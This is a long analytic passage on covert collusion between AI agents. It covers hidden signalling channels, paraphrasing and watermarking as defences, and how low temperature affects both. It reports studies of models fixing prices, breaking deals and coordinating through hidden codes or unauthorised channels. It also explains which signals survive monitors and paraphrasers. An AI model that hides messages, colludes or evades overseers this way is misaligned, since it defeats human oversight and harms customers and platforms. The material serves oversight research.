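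A few bits can also select an action. If two agents already know several harmful plans, they only need to signal which one to follow or when to start. Game theorists have known since Robert Aumann's work in 1974 that small signals can coordinate players, and security researchers already had methods for measuring a leak by its value to an adversary. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this earlier work. The new claim is that when confined agents choose what to leak, a proof that little information can escape no longer implies that little harm can follow.

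### When a capacity limit does limit harm

A bound on leaked bits still supports a conclusion about harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it does not seek out the most damaging fact.
- The sender and the recipient share too little knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them.

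An overseer cannot easily establish that a language model is not strategic, because a trained model has no complete specification to check it against. Shared knowledge is also hard to rule out. Schroeder de Witt points to several studies in which language models reliably converged on the same obvious choices in coordination games. The overseer therefore has the most control over the channel's capacity.

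Reducing capacity works well when the harm depends on many bits. An agent that leaked 8 bits of a 128-bit encryption key through text B would leave 2¹²⁰ possible keys, far too many to try. It would need 16 such texts to leak the whole key. By contrast, a yes-or-no fact has at most 1 bit of entropy, and whether someone has a condition that affects one person in a hundred has only 0.08 bits.

A recipient can get a strong hint even when the channel's capacity is below the fact's entropy. Suppose the company in the example adds noise to the confirmation, so that the supplier misreads the signal 11% of the time. The capacity falls to half a bit, below the fact's entropy of 1 bit, so the condition on capacity holds. But the supplier now guesses correctly about the rival offer 89% of the time, compared with 50% without the signal. If the agent repeats the signal in three confirmations, the total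 capacity exceeds the entropy again, and a majority vote is right about 97% of the time. Schroeder de Witt therefore sets a stricter standard elsewhere in the argument, under which the channel must carry almost no information about the damaging fact, which amounts to closing the channel if the sender is strategic.

### The objection that monitors improve too

One objection is that progress in AI helps the overseer as much as the agents. A more capable monitor can interpret messages more accurately, probe agents more effectively and find more of the hidden channels.

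Schroeder de Witt replies that overseers and agents do not gain equally. Agents can obscure their messages to defeat interpretation, and they can authenticate each other so that an overseer posing as an accomplice gets no answer. If the channel shrinks, they can save it for the most damaging fact. Better monitoring therefore mostly improves control over the flow of information, while better agents become more skilled at using whatever still gets through to coordinate their actions. Developers are unlikely to hold back the skills involved, such as planning, using tools and writing software, because those skills make agents commercially useful.

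The reply is persuasive about capacity, since a damaging one-bit fact still fits in one bit however much monitoring improves. It is weaker on detection, because the balance depends on how often each side succeeds and it includes no measurements of that. Motwani and colleagues saw signs that the balance was shifting towards colluding models even when the overseer was equally capable, but their evidence comes from the GPT-4 generation. An overseer also does not have to catch every message, since a 40% chance of detection was enough to remove the incentive in the trading example.

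If a scheme is perfectly secure, an overseer cannot detect it by reading the messages and has to look at what the agents do. Schroeder de Witt leaves open whether the effects would be visible in time to prevent harm, and recommends designing systems so that undetected communication cannot do unacceptable damage. The company in the example could ask the supplier for a binding price before giving the agent access to the file. The agent could still leak the answer, but the supplier could no longer use it to raise the price of that order.

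### Collusion without a hidden signal

Agents can also collude without a covert channel. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, two models set prices for competing firms over many rounds. Each had instructions to maximise long-term profit, with no suggestion that it should cooperate. The models could see each other's past prices but could not communicate in any other way. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. A later version of the study found the same with GPT-5.2.

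The incentives are enough to explain how this can happen. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied a similar market with four sellers and a production cost of 1.00 per unit. The competitive price is 1.33, at which each seller earns 0.08 per round, and a monopolist would charge 2.05, at which each earns 0.20. A seller that undercuts the others at 1.50 earns 0.34 for one round. If the others respond by charging the competitive price forever, it earns 0.08 per round from then on. Let δ be the value of a unit of profit in the next round relative to one now. Keeping the price high is better than making this cut if

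0.20/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.34 + 0.08·δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least about 0.54. Sellers that care enough about the future can therefore sustain high prices simply because each expects the others to retaliate.

Fish and colleagues found evidence that models reason in this way. When they replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars and let the model continue from there, it set substantially higher prices.

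How much sellers collude depends on the models they use. In Lee's markets, where all four sellers used the same small, inexpensive model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion, although a market with one seller using each model was less collusive than the average single-model market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the least patient seller has the most to gain from undercutting.

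The evidence from real markets is about older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted the software, but not when only one did.

Limiting the entropy of messages would not prevent this kind of collusion, because the sellers need no messages. According to *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026), reading the models' reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard either. Of the nine models tested, the one whose reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. Lee also describes an experiment in which telling agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

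Some agents collude in plain language. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which models ran competing vending machines and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break US antitrust law but later moved towards similar deals. Outside simulations, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. An overseer could have found the emails and the message board by looking in the right place, without a statistical test for hidden signals.

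## What paraphrasing removes and what it leaves

An overseer who cannot detect covert messages can still try to destroy them by having a separate model rewrite each message before delivery. The published covert schemes hide data in the exact sequence of tokens, so the recipient of a rewritten text has the wrong tokens to decode. Rewriting damages watermarks for the same reason, even when the editor only wants to improve the prose. Any signal that survives must be in the meaning of the text or in wording that the rewrite left unchanged.

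### The limit set by meaning

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, defines an *ideal paraphraser* as one that preserves a message's meaning, uses nothing else from the message, and is not given the information the sender wants to pass on. It treats two messages with the same meaning identically, so any signal carried by the difference between them is lost.

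Let M be the hidden message, Y the text that carries it, S the meaning of the text and Y′ the paraphrase. The text depends on the message, the meaning on the text, and the paraphrase only on the meaning:

M → Y → S → Y′

The *data-processing inequality* is a theorem of information theory about chains like this one. Any step can lose information about M, and no later step can recover it. Therefore

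I(M; Y′) ≤ I(M; S) ≤ H(S)

The paraphrase contains no more information about the hidden message than the meaning does, and the meaning contains at most H(S), the semantic entropy for an observer without the sender's private inputs. This limit assumes that the sender uses each meaning as often as it ordinarily occurs. If the sender does not need to look ordinary, they can use all the meanings the overseer would accept equally often, and the limit is then the logarithm of the number of those meanings.

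According to Denamganaï's summary, Motwani and colleagues proved that paraphrasing cannot remove information that a sender puts into the choice of what to say. They therefore consider paraphrasing insufficient to prevent steganography.

Text A can have 16 meanings and text B can have two. The table shows how an ideal paraphrase affects both signals, with the watermark detector set to a 1% false-positive rate.

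| | Text A (prose) | Text B (code) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest covert message, original text | 100 bits | 8 bits |
| Longest covert message, paraphrased | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| Marked copies an ideal watermark catches, original text | 100% | 100% |
| Marked copies an ideal watermark catches, paraphrased | 16% | 2% |

The watermark figures come from applying the bound on the miss rate to meanings instead of texts. For text A, the detector can catch at most 16 × 1% = 16% of the marked copies.

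An ideal watermark needs seven fair choices, and after paraphrasing these must all be about content. That takes 700 tokens at text A's density and 2,800 at text B's. A covert message has no such minimum, so the one bit left in text B could still reveal to a supplier whether its customer has an offer from a rival. Paraphrasing makes longer secrets much harder to pass on. A 128-bit key fits into two texts like A before paraphrasing but would need 32 afterwards.

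These numbers depend on what the overseer counts as meaning. The order of the points in an email, its tone and the examples it uses could count as either wording or content. A paraphraser that standardises them leaves less room for a signal but may remove something the recipient needed.

### How much of a covert message gets through

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured how much hidden information real paraphrasers leave in text. They were concerned that a model could hide reasoning steps from monitors in its phrasing and use them later in the same answer. They first showed that a model can learn to do this. After training on 2,000 examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo used innocuous opening sentences as notes to itself, and its answers matched the user's political views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered without intermediate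 reasoning. Randomly chosen openings gave no benefit. In two of the six training runs, the model did not learn to use the notes accurately.

To test paraphrasing as a defence, they built the strongest hiding schemes they could, since models of the time were unlikely to use such schemes unprompted. Each trial had four steps:

1. An encoder answered a question and hid a random string of bits in the answer.
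2. A paraphraser rewrote the answer.
3. A decoder that knew the scheme tried to recover the bits.
4. GPT-4 compared the original and rewritten answers with a reference answer to measure any loss of quality.

The questions were 256 general requests and 254 maths problems. Two of the schemes adapted watermarks to Llama-2-7B, and four others relied on instructions to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the paraphraser because they wanted a model too weak to read a hidden message and preserve it.

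Some schemes hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, nearly all of them conveyed less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text, and only the schemes that damaged the answers most conveyed more than 1 bit. Llama's answers to the general requests averaged 783 bits of entropy in 1,274 characters, so 3 bits per kilobyte is about half a percent of the entropy.

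The figures are averages, calculated from how often the whole message arrived. A 30-bit message that survives intact in 5% of answers counts as about 1.2 bits per answer. Such an unreliable channel would be nearly useless to a model that needs its hidden notes every time, but an agent that has to succeed only once could try repeatedly. The calculation underestimates capacity because it ignores messages that arrive partly intact, although two other methods gave similar estimates.

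#### What the defence costs

On the maths problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo's paraphrases of GPT-4's answers kept almost all of their advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo's own answers. On the general requests, paraphrasing reduced the judge's preference for the answers over the references by 8%. Roger and Greenblatt expect larger losses where exact wording matters, as in poetry.

At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite GPT-4's answers added about 5% to the cost. It added about 50% to the waiting time, because the smaller model was only twice as fast.

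#### Where it fails

Some choices in a text are too difficult for a weaker paraphrasing model to redo. For example, it may be unable to replace a large prime number meant for a cryptographic program with another suitable one, even if it recognizes that the number could carry a hidden signal. It may also be unable to tell whether two function calls can be safely reordered.

One remedy is to penalize answers that look suspicious or are hard to paraphrase, such as those that use an obscure example where a standard one would do. This rules out the most blatant schemes. But Roger and Greenblatt found that a scheme designed to avoid the penalty still got an average of 2 bits per answer through, with a small loss of quality.

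A paraphraser can notice most hidden messages and still let some information through. Suppose the paraphraser and the recipient each notice an n-bit message with probability q, independently. The message gets through when the recipient notices it and the paraphraser does not, so about nq(1 − q) bits get through on average. For a 30-bit message and a q of 90%, that is 2.7 bits.

Very short signals can be more reliable. Denamganaï cites Mathew and colleagues (2025), who found that one-bit signals optimised against paraphrasers were still decoded correctly more than 90% of the time on the same set of maths problems. Roger and Greenblatt had excluded attacks tailored to a particular paraphraser because they assumed developers would train the paraphraser after the model it guards against.

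The two results are compatible. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and arrives correctly 90% of the time conveys about 0.53 bits of information, well below the 2 bits per answer that Roger and Greenblatt measured. Paraphrasing can therefore remove more than 99% of the entropy available for hidden messages and still leave a reliable answer to one yes-or-no question.

There is less evidence from current models. In Denamganaï's experiment, DeepSeek v4-flash agents acted as sellers in a simulated market, and one seller used a private code in its remarks to tell another whether to lower its price. Rewording the remarks changed the partner's actions much more than those of an uninvolved agent in the same position, so paraphrasing can also help test whether a recipient is responding to a hidden code. The result suggests that rewording disrupts a simple code used by a 2026 model, but the experiment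 did not measure how many bits a more elaborate scheme could preserve. The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte therefore still comes from work on GPT-4 and older models.

Progress could change that figure in either direction. Better paraphrasers should lose less quality and understand more of what they rewrite. But Roger and Greenblatt warn that advanced models trained with long reinforcement-learning runs may find schemes that people would not think of. Rewriting may also reduce quality too much to be practical if the best paraphraser that developers can trust is far weaker than the agent.

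### Watermarks after editing and translation

A watermark has to survive ordinary editing as well as deliberate removal. OpenAI tested textGrain by replacing words in 400-token passages with synonyms. Dolejš reports in *OpenAI zavede vodoznaky pro AI text, neprůstřelné však zdaleka nejsou* that replacing 10% of the words lowered the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% lowered it to 17%.

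By a normal approximation, changing 10% of the words removed about a quarter of the signal, and changing 25% removed more than 60%. One likely reason the loss exceeds the share of words changed is that each new word also spoils the scores of the next few tokens, as in Aaronson's scheme. Synonyms also tend to replace words for which the model had several plausible options, and those are the words that carry the signal.

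A watermark is less likely to survive translation than paraphrasing, because translation replaces nearly every token. Rijo reports that textGrain's mark mostly disappears when someone rewords or translates the text. OpenAI had the same problem with an earlier watermark that it never released. According to The Decoder (2024), the company said that its detector handled paraphrasing well but struggled with translation and with rewriting by another model, and it called bypassing the detector "trivial".

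#### Tests of SynthID-Text

*ByteMark* (2026) reports outside tests of SynthID-Text on continuations of web text after random deletion of 15% of the words or insertion of 15% more tokens. A marked text still scored higher than a human one more than 95% of the time. The green list and a version of Aaronson's scheme also exceeded 95%.

This measure, known as the AUC, can make a damaged watermark look easier to detect than it is. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUC of 95% means the detector catches only half the marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate. *ByteMark* warns that a high AUC after editing does not guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold set on clean text. Pythia, one of the paper's three source models, has no instruction tuning, so its text probably had more entropy than a chatbot's answers.

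In *TTMark* (2026), GPT5-Mini edited 30% of each passage, either by rephrasing or by translating into another language and back. The paper's method, which marks tokens in pairs, increased SynthID-Text's detection rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate by 13.3 percentage points after rephrasing and 12.3 after translation. Ordinary SynthID-Text must therefore have missed at least 12% to 13% of these passages.

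A stronger watermark starts with more signal for paraphrasing to remove. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection of 91% to 95% of unedited 256-token answers at a 0.1% false-positive rate, ahead of comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain. These results don't measure how much of that lead remains after paraphrasing.

#### Rewriting the whole text

Complete paraphrases are closer to the ideal case than scattered edits. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark for models that route each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks. After Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased each text, the detection rate fell to 34.9% for one marked model and 57.0% for another. The detector flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked texts paraphrased the same way, so paraphrasing did not cause extra false positives.

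*Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares several ways of rewriting text that carries one of three types of watermark. Qwen3-14B adds each watermark by following instructions in its prompt. The table gives the range of AUC across the three types, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Edit | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.99–1.00 |
| Translation into French and back | 0.93–0.98 |
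| One paraphrase | 0.87–0.90 |
| Three successive paraphrases | 0.80–0.87 |
| Summary, then expansion to full length | 0.60–0.89 |

Translating into French and back did less damage than a single paraphrase, perhaps because a faithful translation often returns to the same words. Expanding a summary did the most damage to two of the three watermarks. A summary discards most of the wording and some of the content, so the writer of the new version has little of the original text to copy.

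Watermarks that carry an identifier are more fragile, because the detector has to recover every bit. In *WeaveMark* (2026), the detector recovered a 16-bit message from 36.6% of 200-token texts after translation into another language and back, compared with 4.0% for the best competing scheme. Cutting a text short or pasting part of it into another document did much less harm, since both leave long stretches unchanged. With 30-bit messages, *PURA* (2026) found that two earlier schemes recovered almost nothing after paraphrasing.

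### Why no watermark survives every good edit

Better schemes can improve these rates, but Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that no watermark can survive every edit that preserves quality. They assume that an attacker can judge whether an edited text is still as good an answer as the original, and can make small changes that often preserve quality. They also assume that enough of these changes can turn one good answer into almost any other.

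Under these assumptions, a long series of acceptable edits makes the marked text close to a random choice from all good answers. A detector with a low false-positive rate can flag only a small share of those answers, so it will probably miss the edited text. In text A, a random version differs from the marked one in 50 of the 100 choices on average, while the best possible mark at a 1% false-positive rate remains detectable after at most 37 changes.

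The assumptions are plausible for everyday prose, since judging a text is usually easier than writing it and most sentences have many good alternatives. They are less plausible for a long mathematical proof. An attacker may not be able to tell whether an edited proof is still correct, and getting from one valid proof to another may require passing through many invalid ones.

Paraphrasing a whole text to remove a watermark may also not be worth the effort. *Look It Up* (2026) points out that someone who can do this can often generate an unmarked text directly, so it claims robustness only against changes to 10% of the tokens. Its watermark held up reasonably well against deleted words and light paraphrasing, but less well against inserted words. This robustness helps identify text that people copy or edit lightly, which may be most of the text a provider wants to identify.

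In Zhang and colleagues' argument, an attacker's edits can change the meaning of the text as long as its quality stays the same. For example, the edits could change the recommended day from Tuesday to Thursday if both are good advice. An attacker who has to keep the original meaning has fewer versions to choose from, which makes a more durable kind of watermark possible.

### Marks in the meaning and stored outputs

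A *semantic watermark* depends on what a text says. In one design, a secret key divides possible sentence meanings into two groups, and the model regenerates each sentence until its meaning falls in the chosen group. The chance that seven unmarked sentences would all fall in that group is 1 in 128. A paraphrase that preserves the meaning of each sentence also preserves the mark. A rewrite of the whole document may merge or reorder sentences, and *SemField* (2026) treats this kind of rewrite as the true test of a semantic watermark.

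These schemes can use only the semantic entropy, so even an ideal one would catch only 16% of text A's marked copies. The key would also affect what the text says, such as which day a report recommends. Chance would otherwise decide between equally good days, so the average answer is no worse, but copies written with the same key could all favor the same choices.

Other designs generate the random numbers from the text's meaning but still put the mark in the words. Changing a nearby word then rarely spoils the next token's score, because it rarely changes the meaning much. An ideal paraphrase would still remove the mark, since it replaces the words.

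#### Searching stored outputs

A provider can identify its model's text without a watermark by storing every output and searching for those with a similar meaning to the text being checked. European Commission (2026) research on marking machine-written text lists this method, called logging, as one of five, along with watermarking, structural marking, metadata and AI-text detection. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues reported in 2023 that searching 15 million stored outputs detected 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

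Retrieval works even when the prompt largely determines the output, because the prompt itself can make the text distinctive. A program written to meet one company's unusual requirements may be as predictable as text B and still resemble nothing else in the store. Retrieval therefore depends on the text's entropy to an observer who doesn't have the prompt.

Matching a text reliably takes more information as the store of outputs grows. If a provider keeps a billion outputs and wants at most 1% of unrelated texts to match any of them, each comparison can produce a false match only once in 100 billion times. That requires about 37 bits of distinctive content, which is more than short or common answers have.

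A match, like a watermark, does not establish who wrote the first draft. If a person writes a letter and a model corrects only the punctuation, the letter will still match the stored output. Retrieval also requires the provider to keep users' private outputs, and it cannot identify text from models that people run on their own computers.

### Choosing and checking a paraphraser

When an overseer uses a model to paraphrase agents' messages, the choice of model matters as much as the instruction to paraphrase. A copy of the agent's own model would probably write well, but it might recognise the agent's conventions and preserve them. A weaker model is safer in this respect, provided it understands the subject well enough to keep the content. The paraphraser can also add its own signal, such as its provider's watermark.

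A paraphraser needs context to distinguish relevant content from padding. Roger and Greenblatt tested one that saw the user's question and was told to keep only the information relevant to answering it. Such a paraphraser can remove unnecessary content as well as the original wording, and so reduce the semantic entropy.

Giving the paraphraser access to private context is riskier. In the supplier's agent example, a paraphraser that could read the confidential purchasing file might leak it, by mistake or by colluding. It would also fail to meet Denamganaï's definition, under which the paraphraser never sees the secret. The company could instead give it only the order and the standard form of confirmation. The paraphraser would then have no secret to leak, but it could not check whether the agent's statements agreed with the file.

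The overseer also has to check that the rewritten message keeps its meaning. *WoE Wrote It?* uses BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in two texts and gives about 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. The paraphrases averaged 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt averaged 0.13. Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) also judge attacks on watermarks by whether they preserve the meaning and remove the mark.

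A similarity score is a weak check on paraphrased messages that lead to actions, because a paraphrase that changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" or drops the word "not" can still score highly. Comparing names, dates, amounts and negations before and after rewriting would catch many of these errors, and testing whether the recipient can still do its task would catch others. The standard has to be high when messages pass through several agents, because if each rewrite preserves a fact 99% of the time, ten rewrites preserve it only about 90% of the time.

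## What low-temperature decoding does to both signals

Paraphrasing alters a text after a model has written it, but an operator can also reduce the capacity for hidden signals beforehand by lowering the temperature, which makes the model choose its likeliest token more often. This weakens most watermarks. It does much less to stop an agent from leaking private information, and can even make the leak more reliable.

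### How entropy depends on temperature

The temperature T divides the model's scores z, also called logits, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Halving T doubles the gaps between the scores, which gives the leading tokens a larger share. The entropy H of the choice, in natural units (nats), changes at the rate

dH/dT = Var(z)/T³

where Var(z) is the variance of the scores, weighted by the probabilities at temperature T. To derive this, write β for 1/T and Z for the sum of exp(βz) over all tokens. The entropy is then ln Z − β·E(z), where E(z) is the average score. The derivative of ln Z with respect to β is E(z), and the derivative of E(z) is Var(z), so dH/dβ = −β·Var(z). Multiplying by dβ/dT = −1/T² gives the formula.

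Lowering the temperature never raises the entropy of a single choice, because a variance is never negative. The formula assumes that the preceding text stays the same, but temperature also affects which texts the model writes, so an operator still has to measure the total entropy at the setting in use.

Suppose a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1. At temperature T, the odds in favor of the likelier token are 7/3 to the power 1/T, which is about 5.4 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 69 to 1 at T = 0.2. The last two columns of the table are for a 400-token text like A in which all 100 free choices have these odds, with Aaronson's detector set to a 1% false-positive rate.

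| Temperature | Likelier token | Entropy per choice | Entropy of the text | Marked copies detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.88 bits | 88 bits | 47% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.62 bits | 62 bits | 26% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 0.11 bits | 11 bits | 3% |

However, a choice between two tokens with exactly equal scores keeps its full bit at any temperature above zero, because the scores have no variance. The free choices in texts A and B are all exact ties, so a temperature of 0.2 would leave their 100 and 8 bits unchanged. Real choices are usually between tokens with unequal scores, so the table is a better guide to them.

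At T = 0 the softmax would divide by zero, so software treats this setting as *greedy decoding*, which always takes the token with the highest score and breaks ties by a fixed rule. The sampling entropy is then zero, even for texts A and B.

### Watermarks at low temperature

In Aaronson's scheme, each token has a keyed random number R between 0 and 1, and the detector looks for unusually high values. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) gives the exact distribution of R for the chosen token. With the 70–30 choice at T = 0.2, the less likely token is chosen only 1.4% of the time, and its R then averages about 0.986 under this distribution. When the more likely token is chosen, R is spread almost as evenly as in unmarked text. A text with 100 such choices therefore contains one or two informative tokens on average.

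Even an ideal distortion-free watermark would miss 23% of the texts. The text has 11 bits of entropy on average, more than the 6.6 bits needed for a 1% false-positive rate. The misses occur because the model writes the single most likely version 24% of the time, and the key can mark hardly any of those copies.

*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* has the best published comparison. Three open models, OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, continued 1,000 web documents at several temperatures. The table gives the average share of watermarked texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate by the best of the detectors that add up token scores. In the inverse-transform scheme, the key shuffles the vocabulary and a single random number picks the token.

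| Watermark | 200 tokens, T = 0.3 | 200 tokens, T = 0.7 | 400 tokens, T = 0.3 | 400 tokens, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's scheme | 81.5% | 99.4% | 84.9% | 99.3% |
| Inverse transform | 61.3% | 98.7% | 72.9% | 98.5% |
| SynthID-Text | 41.2% | 97.2% | 55.6% | 97.8% |

The differences between temperatures are more informative than the absolute rates. The two OPT models have no instruction tuning, so their text has more entropy than a chatbot's. Chatbot text would probably be harder to detect at every setting.

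Doubling the text length helps surprisingly little at T = 0.3, probably in part because models repeat themselves more at low temperatures. When a model repeats a phrase, the key produces the same random numbers again, so the repeated tokens add little new evidence. Goodness-of-fit tests, which compare the whole distribution of token scores with the distribution expected in unmarked text, can exploit this repetition. At T = 0.3 and 400 tokens, the best of them detected 97.1%, 96.4% and 89.6% of texts for the three schemes. When the researchers removed repeated values from 200-token texts, these tests did slightly worse but remained comparable to the ordinary detectors.

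Using repetition as evidence may lead to false accusations. The researchers measured false positives on human writing, which was less repetitive than the models' output. An unmarked model stuck in a loop could distort the distribution in much the same way. For this reason, Sander and colleagues count each repeated combination of context and token only once.

A lower temperature also reduces any harm the watermark does to the text. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) scored the answers of two small chat models with a reward model, which estimates how well an answer matches human preferences. The gap in scores between marked and unmarked answers narrowed as the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.2, for both the green list and Aaronson's scheme.

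#### Watermarks that can work without sampling

Greedy decoding uses no randomness, so schemes that only replace the source of randomness, such as Aaronson's and SynthID-Text's tournament, produce exactly the text the model would have written anyway. textGrain does too, because its entropy budget is a fraction of the entropy, which is zero. Their detectors therefore do no better than chance, as with any fixed answer.

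The green list can still change which token is chosen, because it adds a boost to the scores. With a boost of 2, greedy decoding picks a green token if its score is within 2 of the highest score. In the 70–30 choice the gap is 0.85, so the software writes a green token whenever at least one of the two is green, which is 75% of the time. By a normal approximation, the detector would identify about 57% of copies of the 400-token text at a 1% false-positive rate.

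The boost distorts the model's output. Greedy decoding alone would always choose the 70% token, but the boost switches about 25 of the 100 choices to the token that the model rated lower. It still cannot mark a near-certain answer such as "Paris", because no other token is close enough in probability.

When Kirchenbauer and colleagues replaced random sampling with beam search, detection of the green-list watermark rose from 98.4% to 99.6%. Beam search follows several candidate texts and keeps the one with the best overall score. Detection improved because the search favours candidates with many green tokens.

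At temperatures between 0 and 1, the effect depends on whether the software adds the boost before or after dividing by T. If it adds the boost before, the division magnifies the boost along with the gaps between logits. At T = 0.2, the software would then pick a green 30% token over the red alternative 99.7% of the time. If it adds the boost after, it would pick the same token only about 10% of the time.

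A provider can also train a watermark into the model's weights, which shifts the token probabilities without a special sampling rule. *MarkTune* (2025) tested this kind of watermark on Qwen3-4B-Base. At a 1% false-positive rate, it detected 98.2% of watermarked texts at temperature 1.0, 96.4% at 0.7 and 94.2% at 0.5. Such a watermark could in principle survive greedy decoding, but *MarkTune* did not test temperatures below 0.5.

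### Why temperature zero does not close a covert channel

A deterministic model gives one output for each input, but different inputs can still lead to different outputs. Suppose that the supplier's agent has read the company's confidential purchasing file and runs at temperature zero. Its confirmation depends on whether the file contains a rival's offer:

- Rival offer: "The order is now confirmed."
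- No rival offer: "The order is confirmed."

The file determines the wording, so the sampling entropy is zero. For an overseer who has not seen the file and considers both cases equally likely, the confirmation has 1 bit of entropy. A supplier that knows the convention learns the answer with certainty.

The text's entropy to an observer is the sampling entropy plus the information the text reveals about the unseen input. Temperature zero removes only the sampling entropy. Lowering the temperature can increase the information revealed, because random sampling adds noise to the agent's signal. For example, an agent choosing between two wordings at T = 1 might write "now confirmed" 70% of the time if there is a rival offer and 30% of the time if there is none. At T = 0, it would always write "now confirmed" if there is a rival offer and never if there is none, so the wording would reveal whether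 the offer exists.

| Temperature | Sampling entropy | Information about the rival offer | Supplier guesses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 bits | 0.12 bits | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.62 bits | 0.38 bits | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.11 bits | 0.89 bits | 98.6% |
| 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |

The overseer sees each wording half the time at every temperature, so the room for a distortion-free watermark and the information leaked about the fact always add up to 1 bit. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces the room for the watermark and increases the leak by the same amount. In practice an agent's lean could be weaker or stronger than this, but as long as its preferred wording depends on the fact, the fact completely determines the wording under greedy decoding.

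Low temperature does obstruct the most efficient published schemes for hiding arbitrary data, because they work by controlling the random draw, and greedy decoding has none. However, a program that controls the server can ignore the temperature setting and output any tokens. An overseer can catch that by re-running the model with a recorded seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) developed this method to stop the theft of a model's weights. The paper notes that the method offers no defence when the leak is the model's own intended behaviour, and the supplier's agent is such a case.

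An agent's private reasoning is another unseen input to its final message. If the software samples the reasoning at an ordinary temperature and only the final message at temperature zero, the message can still vary between runs.

### What low temperature costs and who can set it

Moderately lowering the temperature doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. Without a watermark, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 69.3% at T = 1.0 and 70.6% at T = 0.6 across the 12 benchmarks that Sander and colleagues used. Most of these tasks have a correct answer, so the model gains little from trying unlikely words.

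Open-ended text benefits more from variety. The table gives *MarkTune*'s results for news-like text. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for a language model to predict. MAUVE measures how closely the generated texts as a group resemble human ones, and 1 is the best score.

| Temperature | Perplexity | Repetition of three-token sequences | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
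| 0.7 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1.0 | 12.4 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

An intermediate temperature had the best MAUVE score of these settings. The lowest temperature produced more than twice as much repetition as 0.7, and the highest produced much less predictable text. All these texts carried the trained-in watermark, which may affect the scores.

Greedy decoding also makes it impossible to sample several different answers and choose the best. The loss may be smaller for reasoning models because reinforcement learning has already "collapsed" their entropy, as Sander and colleagues observe. They add that nobody has yet measured the remaining diversity across model families.

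Anyone who runs an open-weight model can set its temperature, even if it is a reasoning model. Sander and colleagues, for example, ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at 0.7 with reasoning switched on. Commercial services don't always allow this. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it fixed the temperature at 1 in the interface. Developers can apparently change the temperature on six older Claude models, since Anthropic warns that doing so can weaken the watermark. An overseer whose agents run on a commercial service may therefore be unable to choose greedy decoding.

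### Why temperature zero is often not reproducible

Greedy decoding should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that in commercial services it does not. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that change can decide which one ranks first. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that ends in "eggs" on one run and "butter" on another. Every later token then depends on different preceding text, so the two outputs can drift far apart.

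The order of addition changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a computation can be fully deterministic for a given batch and still give the same request different scores in another batch. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because the seed controls only the draw. The software also affects the output. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the component that computes attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and the text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts.

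Rinberg and colleagues found that differences in thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's interface were sparse and concentrated at a small number of token positions. Even sparse differences complicate oversight, because two different replies to the same request at temperature zero could be explained by rounding and so are weak evidence of a hidden signal. An agent that hid a signal by varying its wording at near-ties would produce much the same pattern. A provider cannot use the variation from rounding as a watermark, because no key controls it.

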